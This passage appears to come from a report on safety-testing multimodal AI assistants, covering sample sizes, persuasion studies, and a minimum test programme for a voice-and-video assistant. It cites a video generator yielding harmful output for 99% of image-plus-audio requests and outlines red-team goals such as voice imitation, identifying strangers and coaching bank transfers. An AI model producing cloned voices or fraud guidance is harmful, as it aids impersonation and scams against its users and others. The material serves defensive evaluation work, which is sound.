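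Attackers will look for the weakest combination of modalities, however rare it is, so statistics on ordinary use are a poor guide to what they will try. LTX-2, one of the generators that Jiang and colleagues tested, made harmful videos for 99% of requests that combined an image with audio, a pair that few ordinary users may ever send. A developer therefore needs to test at least a small sample from every combination, and a larger one wherever the first sample reveals a problem.

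How small can the sample be? If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in N independent tests is (1 − p)ᴺ. To be 95% sure of noticing at least one failure, a tester needs roughly

N = 3 ÷ p

Three hundred tests without a failure are good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Equally good evidence that it is below 0.1% takes 3,000 tests without a failure. Both figures assume that the test requests resemble the ones the system will face. A developer would learn very little from ten thousand versions of the same request, even if the system passed them all.

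### Is persuasion the wrong thing to worry about?

Some critics may accept that testing is feasible but doubt that studying audiovisual persuasion is worth the money. Valenzuela and Herasimenka, drawing on the 2026 meta-analysis, call text the most immediate and persuasive danger from generative AI. If they are right, a developer who spends the year studying talking avatars could miss how its chatbot persuades people in writing.

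The evidence for that ranking is weak because it doesn't come from direct comparisons of text and video. Even if the ranking is correct, a trial of a voice assistant can test both text and speech by including a group that receives the same replies in writing. The developer then doesn't have to guess in advance which is worse. Weidinger and colleagues report that, by the end of 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI considered how people interact with it. Human studies were therefore scarce in every modality, including text.

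Critics can also point out that the effects are small. For political adverts, Wittenberg and colleagues found that authentic video changed agreement by only 0.08 standard deviations more than a transcript did. But small shifts can add up in a large population. If opinions follow a bell curve centred on the midpoint, a shift of that size moves about 30,000 people in a million from one side to the other.

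That figure is easy to overuse because it depends on viewers paying as much attention as participants in an experiment, the effect lasting, and no opposing video counteracting it. On current evidence, it would be poor value for every developer to run a large experiment on whether video persuades more than text each time it builds a new model. One good shared study, repeated when the technology changes a lot, would be enough.

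The objection doesn't apply to the rest of the testing, because many of the worst harms don't depend on video having an advantage over text. The fraud at Arup required only that an employee believe a video call once, not that he find it 0.2 SD more credible than an email. A woman whose face appears in a fake sexual video is harmed even if every viewer knows it is fake. A cloned voice that gets past a bank's telephone check may not have to persuade a person. The important questions in these cases are whether the system will produce the voice or video and how well the safeguards stop it, and a developer can test both without a persuasion experiment.

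So the case for testing combined modalities is stronger than the case for testing how persuasive they are. A developer with a small budget should start by testing for fraud, abuse, impersonation and dangerous advice. Studies of political persuasion can come later, unless the developer intends its product for campaigning or sees people using it that way.

### A minimum programme for a voice-and-video assistant

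A phone assistant might take speech through the microphone, live video through the camera and typed messages, and answer aloud. Google DeepMind (2026) describes Gemini 3.1 Flash Live in similar terms. The assistant's three inputs can form four combinations of two or more, and speech with live video is likely to be the most common.

A user might hold a bottle of tablets up to the camera and ask, "How many of these can I take?" The question and the picture are each harmless on their own, but the right answer depends on both, and perhaps on whether the voice belongs to a child. At the capability layer, a tester could send 3,000 risky requests like this that combine speech with video, and 300 for each of the other three combinations. Each would need a harmless counterpart, such as the same question about a tin of mints, to check whether the assistant refuses everything, which brings the total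 to 7,800 requests.

For a few hundred of the combined test cases, the tester should also pair each risky part with a harmless one, to separate the effect of the combination from the effects of its parts. Some of the speech must come from real people of different ages and accents, because GPT-Live did better in tests that used synthetic voices reading prepared text. The tests should run in the finished app. A judge model could score most of the answers. If two people each checked 500 answers, at two minutes per answer, that would take about 33 hours in total.

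Meanwhile, red teamers would try to make the assistant imitate a relative's voice, identify strangers on camera or talk someone through a bank transfer. They should record how much time and skill each success took, since a method that takes an expert a week is less urgent to fix than one a teenager finds in ten minutes.

At the human interaction layer, the developer could randomly assign people to receive the same advice in writing, by voice, or by voice with the camera on. Some of the advice would contain a mistake with no lasting consequences, which the developer would explain afterwards. The trial would measure whether people followed the mistake, whether they checked it elsewhere and how confident they were. If people's views measured beforehand have a correlation of 0.8 with their later answers, detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 140 people per group, or 420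 in all. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 1,700 in all. The smaller trial is enough as a minimum, provided the developer doesn't report a null result as proof that voice makes no difference.

Emotional reliance develops too slowly to show up in one session. A smaller group could use the assistant for several weeks and regularly answer questions about sleep, loneliness and time spent with other people. Researchers would need a comparison group using the text version, because people who become lonelier might start using any assistant more.

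Most evidence about systemic impact has to be collected after release. Weidinger and colleagues compare this with medicine, where reports of side effects led health authorities to identify heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, mainly in young men, and adjust the advice on doses. The equivalent for the assistant would be a simple way for users, banks and hospitals to report harm, with someone outside the company able to see the reports. Releasing the assistant to a small share of users first would limit the damage from anything the tests missed. If banks reported that the assistant had helped customers follow a scammer's instructions, the developer would add those conversations to the capability tests.

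After a minor update, the developer could rerun a fixed sample of the capability tests and repeat the human trial only if the voice, camera features or conversation style has changed. If it relies on results from a related model, it should run a few hundred matched requests on both models to check that the results carry over.

Weidinger and colleagues argue that evaluations need to have real consequences, so the developer should decide before testing which results would delay the release. One failure in 3,000 requests about medicines might be acceptable if the assistant read a label too cautiously, but not if it recommended a lethal dose. If the camera caused too many serious mistakes, the developer could release the voice assistant without it and turn the camera on when a later version passed.
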